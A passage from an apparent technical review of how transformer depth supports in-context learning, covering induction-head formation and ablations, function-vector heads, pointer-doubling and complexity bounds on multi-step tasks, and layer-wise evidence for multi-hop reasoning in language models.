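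The second-layer heads were highly redundant. Accuracy was around 98 per cent both when the strongest head was removed and when it was the only one kept. Removing any other single head had almost no effect. A researcher who removed heads one at a time would conclude that most of them did nothing, although several could do much of the task alone. When Singh and colleagues trained models with only one active head in the second layer, each learned the task, but more slowly.

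To find out what delays the circuit, they clamped activations, which means holding them at chosen values throughout training as if the model had already learned that part. A simple calculation shows why this is informative. Suppose that a model must learn three numbers whose product should equal a target $y$:

$$\mathcal L = \tfrac12 (y - abc)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial a} = (y-abc)\,bc$$

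At the start all three are small, so the product of any two is tiny and the third hardly moves. The loss stays flat until the numbers have grown enough to speed each other up, and then it drops quickly. If $b$ and $c$ start at their final values, $a$ improves smoothly and there is no plateau.

Singh and colleagues tested a model with one active second-layer head. When they supplied perfect attention to the previous token from the start, the abrupt change remained much like the original. Supplying everything the first layer computes shortened the change from about 200,000 training steps to about 75,000. When they supplied the entire matching operation, leaving the model to learn only copying, the loss fell smoothly. When they supplied copying instead, a small plateau remained, and it mostly disappeared once they also supplied the first layer. They concluded that three parts have to form together: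 the first layer's copying of the previous token, the second layer's matching, and the second layer's copying of the label to the output.

Copying was not always easy, although researchers had mostly assumed it was. Increasing the number of possible labels slowed copying and delayed the whole change, while increasing the number of image classes slowed matching.

Muşat and colleagues arrived at almost the same three parts mathematically. For a simplified two-layer model, they proved that training can move the weights in only 19 independent directions, however large the model is. In their experiments, the weights moved far in only three of these directions, one for each part of the circuit. Training in those three directions alone gave nearly the same loss curve.

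They also proved that the parts form in the reverse of the order in which the model uses them. Before any head has learned where to attend, the second layer returns an average of everything in the context, which contains a little of the correct label. Learning to output this average therefore reduces the loss. Matching then becomes useful, because the untrained first layer already carries a faint trace of each item to its label. Sharp attention to the preceding item comes last. The time to learn all three parts grows with the square of the number of item-label pairs, so twice as many pairs should take about four times as long. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that the inputs are orthogonal and that only the three parameters can change, so the order may differ in a language model.

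### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated attention heads in models of a size that people use. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B has 48 layers and 2,304 heads. They ranked all heads by how strongly they attended to the right place in repeated random tokens, then replaced the outputs of the top 1 per cent (about ten heads in Llama-3-8B) or 3 per cent with averages over ordinary text. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, so that the layers' positions could not explain any difference.

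The prompts gave labelled examples and asked for the label of a new case. In the repetition task, the model had to distinguish sequences such as "X H X H" from random letters. In the word-pair task, it had to distinguish a fruit followed by an animal from a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The labels were the nonsense words "Foo" and "Bar", so the model had to rely on the examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent with ten examples, where guessing would give 50.

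| Model and task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

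These are large effects for so few heads, especially in Llama-3-8B. On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When the task was to judge whether a sentence was subjective, removing induction heads that made up 1 per cent of Llama-3-8B's heads reduced this benefit by 63.8 per cent, while removing random heads reduced it by 11.8 per cent. When the task was to judge the sentiment of film reviews, the reduction was 113 per cent, meaning the model was less accurate with the examples than without them. On a hate-speech task, however, removing induction heads from Llama-3-8B was not clearly more harmful than removing random ones.

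Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that induction would need, from each token to the tokens that had followed similar ones. On the repetition task in Llama-3-8B, accuracy fell by 26.0 points when they blocked this attention in the top 1 per cent of heads, compared with 31.6 when they removed the same heads. They take this as evidence that the heads work by matching and copying. But at the final colon of the prompt, where the model must produce a label, this blocks attention to every earlier label, so it would disable any head that reads the labels from that position, whatever the head does with them.

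### Function-vector heads

Models can also learn from examples in the prompt without copying from them. A model that sees "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" has to produce "slow", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Some attention heads carry a function vector, which represents the task, here something like "give the opposite". Adding this vector to a run without useful examples can make the model do the task.

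*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To identify function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompts no longer showed the task, inserted the head's average output, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

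Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function-vector score had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. Function-vector heads lay in slightly later layers. The two scores were correlated, though, and the typical function-vector head ranked at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

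Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of between 1 and 20 per cent of the heads with averages, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models, though removing induction heads still reduced it more than removing random ones. To separate the two types, they repeated the test, excluding from each type any heads that ranked in the top 2 per cent for the other. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then had about as little effect as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

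The result was the opposite on the score that Olsson and colleagues had used, which is the difference between the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects narrowed as model size increased. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using the term "in-context learning" for two different quantities.

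Yin and Steinhardt also suspect that earlier ablations of induction heads did damage because some of those heads carried function vectors. This does not convincingly explain Crosbie and Shutova's results. If Llama-3-8B resembles the models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, most of its function-vector heads rank below the top 3 per cent for induction, so Crosbie and Shutova would have left them in place. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. Crosbie and Shutova always asked for a label that had already appeared in the examples, so a head could answer by copying the right label. In Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, the prompt does not contain the answer to the query, so copying should be much less useful. Confirming this explanation would require running both sets of tasks on the same model.

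### What is left for the layers beyond the second

Olsson and colleagues' own score allows a rough estimate of how much induction heads add in deeper models. For a shallow and a deep model, the definition of the score gives

$$L_{500}^{\text{shallow}} - L_{500}^{\text{deep}} = \big(L_{50}^{\text{shallow}} - L_{50}^{\text{deep}}\big) - \big(S^{\text{shallow}} - S^{\text{deep}}\big)$$

After the phase change, $S$ was about 0.4 nats in every model they tested, from two layers to 40, so the last bracket is close to zero. The deep model's lead at token 500 is therefore about the same as its lead at token 50. Most of the difference between the large models arose within the first ten tokens, where there is hardly anything to copy, so knowledge stored in the weights is a more plausible source than copying. The larger models were also wider and had more parameters, so one can't attribute the whole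 lead to depth.

However, a reduction of 0.4 nats is harder to achieve from a lower starting loss, because the easy tokens are already well predicted. Large models may need better induction heads, ones that match meanings as well as tokens, to achieve the same reduction. Induction would then help deep models maintain their lower loss late in a text, but would not explain why their loss was lower to begin with.

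Another defence is that models build other mechanisms from induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through training and found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads only at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up carrying function vectors earlier had high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They found no head that changed in the opposite direction. If models need the simpler induction mechanism to learn the better function-vector one, then the effect of removing induction heads after training understates what they contributed.

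This is plausible but far from established. Some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt also consider that the heads may never have switched and may instead do several things at once. They think this is less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage. The direct test would be to stop induction heads from forming during training and see whether function-vector heads still appear. Yin and Steinhardt suggest such an experiment, and the clamping method of Singh and colleagues could probably be adapted for it.

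Even a positive result would be only weak evidence that induction heads explain the gains from depth. It would show that a two-layer circuit helps training, but the benefit of the additional layers would come from whatever the later mechanism computes. For function vectors, one proposal comes from Raj and Reddy (2026), who argue in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* that a deep model can use a partly formed function vector to select what to extract from the context next, whereas a one-layer model has to extract everything at once.

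## Problems that need several layers in sequence

Raj and Reddy's proposal is one version of a broader account of depth, in which each layer allows one more step that depends on the results of earlier steps. A layer processes every position in the text at once, so it can do many operations in parallel. But an attention head cannot use the output of another head in the same layer. If a prediction depends on a chain of such outputs, each computed from the one before, the model needs several layers in sequence.

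For some problems, a transformer can work through a chain of eight steps in far fewer than eight layers, and much of the theory is about which problems allow this.

### Eight lookups in five layers

An induction head does a single lookup. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky define a task that chains such lookups together. Let find(*i*) be the position just after the most recent earlier occurrence of the token at position *i*. In the *k*-hop task, the model applies find *k* times and outputs the token it arrives at:

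$$\text{answer}_i = x_{\text{find}^k(i)}, \qquad \text{find}^k(i) = \text{find}\big(\text{find}^{k-1}(i)\big)$$

One hop is the ordinary induction task. In the example text "baebcabebdea", one hop from the final *a* gives *b*, because *b* followed the previous *a*. Two hops give *c*, because *c* followed the *b* before that one. If the chain reaches a token with no earlier occurrence before it has made *k* hops, the answer is "none".

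The obvious method makes one hop per layer. The first layer copies each position's previous token, as in an induction head, and each later layer does one lookup, so eight hops take nine layers. Pointer doubling is faster. It uses the fact that

$$\text{find}^{2m}(i) = \text{find}^m\big(\text{find}^m(i)\big)$$

Suppose every position already stores a pointer to the position *m* hops away. A head can attend to that position and read the pointer stored there, which leads *m* hops further. One layer is enough for this, since fetching the content of a given position is one of the basic attention operations that Yang and colleagues list. Each layer therefore doubles the number of hops.

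In the 17-token text H I G H F G E F D E C D B C A B A, for example, the final A leads to B, B leads to C, and so on until the eighth hop reaches I. The table shows the pointers stored at the relevant positions.

| Position | Token | 1 hop (after layer 2) | 2 hops (after layer 3) | 4 hops (after layer 4) | 8 hops (after layer 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | A | 16 | 14 | 10 | 2 |
| 16 | B | 14 | 12 | 8 | none |
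| 14 | C | 12 | 10 | 6 | none |
| 12 | D | 10 | 8 | 4 | none |
| 10 | E | 8 | 6 | 2 | none |

In layer 3, the final position reads the pointer at position 16, which leads to 14. In layer 4, it reads the two-hop pointer at 14, which leads to 10. In layer 5, it reads the four-hop pointer at 10, which leads to position 2, where the token is I. The final position has read from only three positions since its first hop. This works because the model was computing pointers for all the other positions in parallel, before it was clear which ones the final position would use.

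Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky prove that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for *k* hops, whatever the value of *k*, with one head per layer and a width that does not grow with *k* or with the length of the text. For example, 6 layers are enough for 16 hops, and 11 are enough for 1,000. Recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a memory of limited size, need either at least *k* layers or a width that grows at least in proportion to $N/k^6$, where *N* is the number of tokens in the text.

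They also trained transformers of two to six layers, with 500,000 to 5 million parameters, on a mixture of tasks from 0 to 16 hops. The texts had 100 tokens drawn from an alphabet of four. Each added layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could learn. The four-layer model did well up to 4 hops, the five-layer model up to 8 and the six-layer model up to 16, which matches the formula. Many attention patterns matched intermediate points of the chain, which suggests that the models had learned something close to pointer doubling.

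The claim that fewer layers must fail rests on an unproven conjecture. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky show that a group of machines, each with far less memory than the input needs, can simulate a transformer by exchanging messages in a number of rounds proportional to the number of layers. The "one-versus-two cycle" conjecture, which computer scientists widely believe, is that such machines need at least on the order of $\log N$ rounds to distinguish one ring of *N* nodes from two rings of half the size. If it is true, the depth needed for *k* hops must grow with $\log k$.

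Even then, the result applies only when *k* grows as a power of the text length (no faster than its square root) and the number of heads times the width stays well below *k*. It also gives only the rate at which the required number of layers grows, so it does not prove that four layers are too few for eight hops; the evidence for that comes from the trained models.

### What a fixed number of layers cannot do

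A model with a fixed number of layers can do *k* hops only up to some limit, unless it becomes much larger in other ways. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) extends this idea to two long-studied problems in computer science. It builds on the known result that fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and moderate size whose gates can count how many inputs are on. The two problems lie outside this class if standard conjectures in complexity theory are true.

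One such problem is recognising regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check by reading from left to right. The harder cases amount to keeping track of a changing state. For example, each token might specify a way to rearrange five cups in a row, and the model must give their final order. Applying *n* moves one at a time takes *n* steps. But two successive rearrangements are equivalent to a single one, so a model can merge neighbouring pairs, reducing eight moves to four, then two, then one. This takes three rounds, and *n* moves take about $\log_2 n$ rounds.

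Merrill and Sabharwal prove that $4\lceil \log_2 n\rceil + 5$ layers are enough to recognize any regular language on strings of length *n*. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for strings of up to 64 tokens, and 80 layers for up to 262,144. The paper's introduction gives limits of 107 and 440,000 tokens because it ignores the rounding. They also give a version with fixed weights that can process strings of any length by repeating one block of eight layers more times for longer strings.

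The other problem is deciding whether a network of points and links contains a path from one point to another. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ be true if there is a path of at most $2^\ell$ links from *i* to *j*. Then

$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \text{ is true if, for some } k, \; B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j) \text{ are both true.}$$

This construction uses the doubling trick again. It needs $2\lceil \log_2 n\rceil + 18$ layers for *n* points, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. These figures overstate what a real model could do, because the construction also needs $n^3$ blank tokens as working space, which is 2.1 million tokens for 128 points and about $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion. Some of its heads must also attend to later tokens, which heads in ordinary language models can't do.

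If another standard conjecture is true, even logarithmic depth is not enough for some problems, such as computing the output of an arbitrary logic circuit, where each gate may depend on the one before.

To see what training finds, Merrill and Sabharwal used a version of the cup problem with the 60 even permutations of five objects. They trained standard transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 moves. For each shape of model they trained several copies and recorded the longest sequence on which the best copy was at least 95 per cent accurate. One series had 6 to 24 layers at a width of 512, and the other had 6 layers at widths of 128 to 1,024. The fitted lines were

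$$\text{layers} = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8, \qquad n = 7.2 \log_2(\text{width}) - 41.7$$

Doubling the sequence length therefore required about five more layers, while doubling the width added only about seven moves. According to the fitted lines, a model of width 512 can track about 23 moves with 6 layers and about 310 with 24. Reaching 310 moves with 6 layers would take a width of several hundred trillion. That number is not reliable, because the line for width is based on only four widths, but the difference between the two slopes is very large.

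The depth slope is close to the theoretical value of 4. This lends some support to the theory but does not prove that the trained models merge moves the way the construction does.

### When steps cannot run in parallel

Pointer doubling requires knowing every possible next step in advance. This is possible in *k*-hop because the earlier text fully determines where each position leads. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) constructs a task in which information needed to determine the next steps comes last.

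Their task resembles planning a journey of *L* legs. The text first gives a table for each leg, which lists where one ends up from each town with each means of transport, and the tables appear in reverse order. It then gives the starting point and a query that states which means of transport to use on the later legs. In symbols, the model has to compute

$$i_1 = f_1(i_0), \quad i_2 = f_2(w_1, i_1), \quad \dots, \quad i_L = f_L(w_{L-1}, i_{L-1})$$

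where the $f$'s are the tables and the $w$'s are the parts of the query. Chen and colleagues prove that a model with *L* layers cannot solve this task on long texts unless its size grows as a power of the text length. With $L+1$ layers, the size has to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the length. The bound relies on no unproven conjecture, and they describe it as the first of this kind for decoders with more than one layer.

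The task seems to be difficult because the query comes after the tables, so the positions holding the tables cannot attend to it. The model can't merge the tables for legs 3 and 4 without information on whether the traveller is going by train or by bus. The final position can attend to the query, but the model must follow the chain from there. A transformer encoder, in which every token can attend to every other, needs only on the order of $\log L$ layers. By the same reasoning, a language model that received the query before the tables could use pointer doubling.

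The proof extends the argument about Alice and Bob for one-layer models. Each person now holds one table, and people earlier in the text forget what they hear from people later in it, just as later tokens cannot affect earlier ones. Chen and colleagues show, layer by layer, that large sets of different tables lead to the same messages. After *L* layers, the final position cannot distinguish two versions of the last table that require different answers. A comparable proof for encoders would settle major open problems about circuits, which may be why nobody has found one.

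This theorem shows how the required model size grows as texts get longer without limit, and that a single extra layer can change this growth completely. It has almost no bearing on models of practical size, because it rules out only models for which heads × head size × bits of precision is at most $n^{2^{-4L}}$. For two layers and a text of a million tokens, that threshold is about 1.06, which any real model exceeds.

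The number of steps in a problem is a poor guide to the number of layers it needs. A model can follow eight hops in five layers if it can prepare for them in advance, but it may need nine layers to follow eight legs of a journey when the query comes at the end.

### Replacing layers with width or written steps

Extra width can replace layers when the text is short compared with the model's size. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer needs a size that grows in proportion to the length of the text to do a single lookup. If the width equals the length of the text, one attention layer can gather the whole text at one position, and the MLP can do the rest of the computation. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* excludes this case as trivial because its theorems allow MLPs to compute any function, however much computation that takes, but a real MLP might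 need an impractical number of neurons.

Smaller increases in width do not seem to replace layers in this way. In the *k*-hop experiments, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky found that the number of layers needed still grew with $\log k$ when they trained wider models. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth model stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows as any power of the text length. If the conjectures hold, the width of a fixed-depth model would have to grow faster than any such power to solve the cup problem or find paths. Merrill and Sabharwal note that width may matter more than depth for tasks that require a lot of stored knowledge or divide easily into independent parts.

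Written intermediate steps are a more practical replacement. When a model writes a token and reads it back, the information goes through all the layers again, so even a shallow model can carry out a long chain of steps. A small one-layer model can solve the journey task of Chen and colleagues by writing *L* steps. A one-layer model can also solve *k*-hop with a number of written steps proportional to *k*. With fewer than *k* steps, its size must again grow at least in proportion to $N/k^6$.

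Writing out steps, however, loses the benefit of doubling. Sixteen hops take six layers or about sixteen written steps, and each step needs a full run of the model. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth model stays within TC⁰ if the number of steps it writes is proportional to $\log n$, whereas a model with that many layers can solve both of their problems.

When loss is measured on ordinary text, the model cannot insert steps of its own, so its layers have to do any work the text leaves out. But people often write out their intermediate results, and the model can read these instead of computing them. Predicting a proof that shows every step probably takes less depth than predicting one that states only the theorem and the conclusion.

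### Choosing what to extract next

In the tasks above, the text itself specifies what to look up. Raj and Reddy study a task where the model must infer a hidden quantity from noisy examples, and where choosing what to measure is part of the problem. Each context contains many examples of inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i$, with

$$y_i = \theta\cdot x_i + \text{noise}$$

The vector $\theta$ is unknown but constant within a context, and the model has to predict the output for a new input. Each layer can pass on only *d* numbers, each an average over the examples, and the total, *M* = *d* × depth, is fixed. If *M* is eight, for example, one layer can pass on eight numbers or eight layers can pass on one each. Depth can therefore help only if one layer's results change which averages the next layer computes.

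The input components are independent and have a variance of 1, so the average of $y_i x_i$ is close to $\theta$. What layer $\ell$ passes on is

$$\varphi_\ell = W_\ell(\theta + \xi)$$

where $\xi$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$ in each direction. The matrix $W_\ell$ sets the directions in which the layer measures $\theta$. A one-layer model has to choose all its directions in advance. A deeper model can choose each direction after seeing the earlier results.

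This freedom is worthless if $\theta$ has a Gaussian distribution. Suppose one component has variance $v$ before the model measures it. Afterwards the remaining variance is

$$\frac{v\tau^2}{v+\tau^2}$$

With $v = 1$ and $\tau^2 = 0.25$, the variance left after the reading is 0.2, whether the reading was 3 or −0.1. The reading changes the best estimate but not the uncertainty about that component or any other. The best set of measurements is therefore the same in every context, and one layer can make them all. Raj and Reddy show that this also holds for correlated components, where the best directions to measure are those in which $\theta$ varies most.

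A prior shaped like a tree gives a different result. In a tree with two levels of branching, $\theta$ has three components, one for the root and one for each of its two children. The sign of the root component determines which child is in use, and the other child's component is zero. Leaving out the overall scale, and halving the size at the second level, there are four equally likely vectors:

| Path | Root | Child after + | Child after − |
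|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| +, − | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| −, + | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −, − | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Two layers that pass on one number each can measure the root first and then the child selected by the root's sign. A single layer that passes on two numbers must choose both measurements before the root's sign is available. If it measures the root and one child, it gets no information about the second sign in half of all contexts. It can instead measure the root and the sum of the two children divided by $\sqrt 2$, which keeps the noise at the same level. This always gives some information about the second sign, but with a signal of 0.35 instead of 0.5.

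Without noise, a signal of 0.35 would identify the sign perfectly. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, the two-layer plan gets the second sign wrong about 2.3 per cent of the time and the fixed plan about 7.9 per cent. Mixing in some of the root component improves the fixed plan, but no fixed pair of directions does as well as the two-layer plan in this example.

The gap widens in larger trees. A fixed measurement that covers all $2^m$ nodes at level *m* weakens the signal by a factor of $2^{m/2}$, while an adaptive one needs to cover only one node. Raj and Reddy estimate that, in an eight-level tree with the noise they chose, the symmetric fixed plan can follow the path for about three levels and the adaptive plan for five or six.

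Raj and Reddy tested this by training three kinds of model. One had *M* layers that each passed on a single number, one had a single layer that passed on *M* numbers and used the same MLPs, and one had a single layer and no MLPs. With a Gaussian prior, all three reached about the same loss. With the tree prior, the deep model did better than the other two, and the one-layer model with MLPs matched the best fixed plan found by numerical search. The deep model still fell short of the simple adaptive plan. They ruled out a shortage of examples and weak MLPs as explanations, so training apparently failed to find a strategy that the architecture allowed.

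They used activation patching to test whether the deep model's measurements were adaptive, since a lower loss alone does not show this. They recorded the keys, which determine what each layer measures, while an eight-layer model processed a context from one path in the tree. They then ran the model on a context from another path and replaced its keys with the recorded ones, starting at a chosen layer. If the model always made the same measurements, this would change little. Instead, the loss rose a great deal when the two paths separated near the root and the replacement began in an early layer. The effect disappeared when the paths were nearly the same or the replacement began in a late layer.

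This is good causal evidence for adaptive inference in a model built to show it. The model's unusual architecture kept the examples unchanged throughout and let each layer communicate only a single number, whereas standard attention layers can pass on thousands. Raj and Reddy found that depth also helped in more conventional models, including ones with ordinary softmax attention, but it is still unknown whether communication in a language model is ever limited enough for this to matter.

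### Layers as steps of gradient descent

Depth can also help in regression without any change in what the layers measure. Raj and Reddy contrast their theory with that of Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in which each layer takes one step of gradient descent, meaning that it adjusts an estimate of $\theta$ to reduce the error on the examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\ell+1} = \hat\theta_\ell + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i - \hat\theta_\ell\cdot x_i\big)\,x_i$$

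Here $\eta$ is the step size. If there is no noise and the inputs are uncorrelated, each layer multiplies the error in a given direction by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the variance of the inputs in that direction. With $\eta = 1$, one layer removes all the error in a direction with a variance of 1. In a direction with a variance of 0.1, 35 per cent of the error remains after 10 layers, 12 per cent after 20 and 1.5 per cent after 40.

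If the input variances are the same in every context, the model can learn them in training and rescale the inputs so that a single step is enough. Depth becomes useful when the variances differ between contexts, because no fixed rescaling is then right for all of them. This is compatible with the result for Gaussian priors, which assumes the same known input variances in every context.

The two accounts predict different benefits from an extra layer. In the tree task, each extra layer can resolve one more branch until the tree ends or the noise becomes too strong. In gradient descent, every layer repeats the same operation on a smaller remaining error, so the gains shrink gradually but never reach zero.

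### What the account predicts

For a single task with a fixed number of dependent steps, loss should fall substantially as layers are added until the model is deep enough for the task, and only a little after that. The *k*-hop models behaved this way. Ordinary text combines many tasks that need different depths, so average loss could decline smoothly even if each task had a sharp threshold. A smooth curve of loss against depth is therefore not evidence against the account.

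Gains beyond 30 or 40 layers are harder to explain. Where pointer doubling works, 32 layers are enough for more than a billion hops, and no text requires that many. The account can explain gains at such depths only if many predictions involve steps that cannot run in parallel, or if each step takes several layers. The cup experiments somewhat support the second possibility. On their fitted line, 24 layers can track about 310 moves and 48 layers about 10,000, so a deeper model could keep improving on very long sequences. How often ordinary text requires this kind of tracking is unknown and can't be derived from the theory.

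The constructions also show only that suitable weights exist. The experiments show that training can find such weights, but nearly all of them used small models trained directly on the task, in one case with 100 million examples. A language model probably sees long chains of dependent steps much less often, and it can usually reduce its loss more easily by learning vocabulary, grammar and facts. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested models on family relationships and found only limited evidence that pretrained language models use more of their depth for longer chains, and clearer evidence after training on the task.

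## Whether trained models place later reasoning steps in later layers

If extra layers help by allowing longer chains of reasoning steps, trained models should carry out later steps in later layers and use more layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues looked for both patterns in Llama and Qwen models and found neither. Other researchers have found steps in the expected order, most clearly in models trained on a single kind of problem. In pretrained models, their best evidence comes from questions with only two steps.

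### When a token stops mattering

If a model completes "5 + 7 + 3 =" by adding 5 and 7 in early layers and adding 3 in later ones, the vector at "3" should affect the answer until a later layer than the vectors at "5" and "7" do. Csordás and colleagues tested for this with residual erasure, their version of mean ablation, which shows the last layer at which each token still affects the answer.

They also used integrated gradients. This method estimates how much a vector $h$ contributes to an output $F$ by moving from a neutral baseline $h'$ to $h$ and adding up the gradient along the way:

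$$(h-h')\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla F\big(h'+\alpha(h-h')\big)\,d\alpha$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, all tokens in an arithmetic question mattered about equally until the middle of the model and very little after that. Tokens from later steps mattered no deeper into the model than tokens from earlier ones. The results for a two-hop question were less clear, but the second half of the model again showed no sign of useful computation. The 70B model behaved the same way. Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but no more for later steps than for earlier ones.

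However, erasure shows only when information leaves a token, not what happens to it afterwards. If the final position collected all three numbers in the middle layers and then added them one at a time, the three tokens would stop mattering at the same layer even though the additions happened in sequence.

To compare many problems, Csordás, Manning and Potts computed a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance $e_l$:

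$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

Researchers measured each layer's importance by skipping it for the first part of a text and recording how much the later layers' updates changed at the positions that followed. From these measurements they computed a score that should rise if harder problems rely on later layers. They used 20 random examples for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and for each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of hops. They concluded that the models put every problem through the same fixed amount of computation, though they acknowledged that this does not explain how the models solve the problems.

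### Harder benchmarks and reasoning training

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, asked whether training a model to reason at length makes it use more layers. They compared Qwen2.5 models of 28 to 64 layers with versions that DeepSeek had trained on long written reasoning. They measured effective depth, the layer at which a model seems to switch from building up information to refining a prediction.

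They located this switch with three rules. The cosine rule places it where the layers' updates stop pointing against the residual stream and start pointing along it. The divergence rule places it where the difference between the logit lens prediction and the final prediction falls below half its maximum. The overlap rule places it where the five most likely tokens in those two predictions begin to overlap by more than 30 per cent. The table gives the layer of the switch in the 64-layer models. HellaSwag tests understanding of everyday descriptions, GSM8K contains school-level maths problems, and AIME24 is a high-school maths contest.

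| Model and rule | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, cosine | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| Base model, divergence | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| Base model, overlap | 61 | 59 | 60 |
| Reasoning-trained, cosine | 42 | 42 | 46 |
| Reasoning-trained, divergence | 58 | 55 | 57 |
| Reasoning-trained, overlap | 61 | 58 | 58 |

The switch did not consistently come later on harder benchmarks, and reasoning training never moved it later. Hu and colleagues infer that reasoning-trained models do better because they reason over longer texts, not because they compute more deeply for each token.

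This is plausible, but the measures are weak. The cosine rule places the switch about two thirds of the way through the model, while the other two rules place it near the end. In the smallest reasoning-trained model, the divergence rule placed it at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layers 20 and 24 on the other two benchmarks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are somewhat unstable. Curth and colleagues also object that these metrics average over all of an answer's tokens. If a contest problem is hard because its solution is long, the typical token in that solution could be as easy to predict as one in the solution to a school problem.

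### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Evidence that models reason in ordered steps comes from studies of individual questions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used attribution graphs to form hypotheses about how the model produced a particular answer, then tested those hypotheses by altering the model's internal activity. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represented "Texas" as an intermediate step before reaching "Austin".

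The researchers could also manipulate this step. This matters because a model might represent Texas only because it associates Texas with Dallas, without using Texas to find the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues took signs of both steps occurring together as an indication of two-hop reasoning, which is weaker evidence than an intervention provides.

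Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits span several layers, but they knew of no evidence that the same mechanism can produce the output in some cases and supply an intermediate result to another high-level mechanism in others. The Dallas example is close to such evidence, because the lookup that produces "Texas" on the way to "Austin" could also produce the answer when the model is asked which state contains Dallas. However, one would have to show that the model uses the same mechanism for both.

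Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, measured where in a model each step of a two-step prompt happens. They wrote 82,020 prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model must find John Lennon before it can find Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped any prompt that a model could still answer correctly when part of the first step was removed, leaving, for example, "The spouse of Imagine is".

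They read the internal vectors with Patchscopes, which inserts a vector from the original run into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector represents. If the resulting text named John Lennon, they counted the first answer as present at that layer. They looked for the first answer at the end of "Imagine" and for the second at the end of the whole prompt. The table gives the average layer at which each answer first appeared, excluding cases where it never appeared.

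| Model | Layers | First answer, model right | First answer, model wrong | Second answer, model right | Second answer, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

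In every model, the second answer appeared in a later layer on average than the first, as the step account predicts. The measured layers may be earlier than the true ones, because the second run's own layers could complete a lookup that the original run had only begun.

Biran and colleagues studied failures in which the model could answer each half of a question separately but not the combined question. They suspected that the model found the first answer too late, when the computation might already have passed the layers storing the facts needed for the second half. The table supports this only weakly, since in two of the six models the first answer appeared slightly earlier in failed cases than in successful ones.

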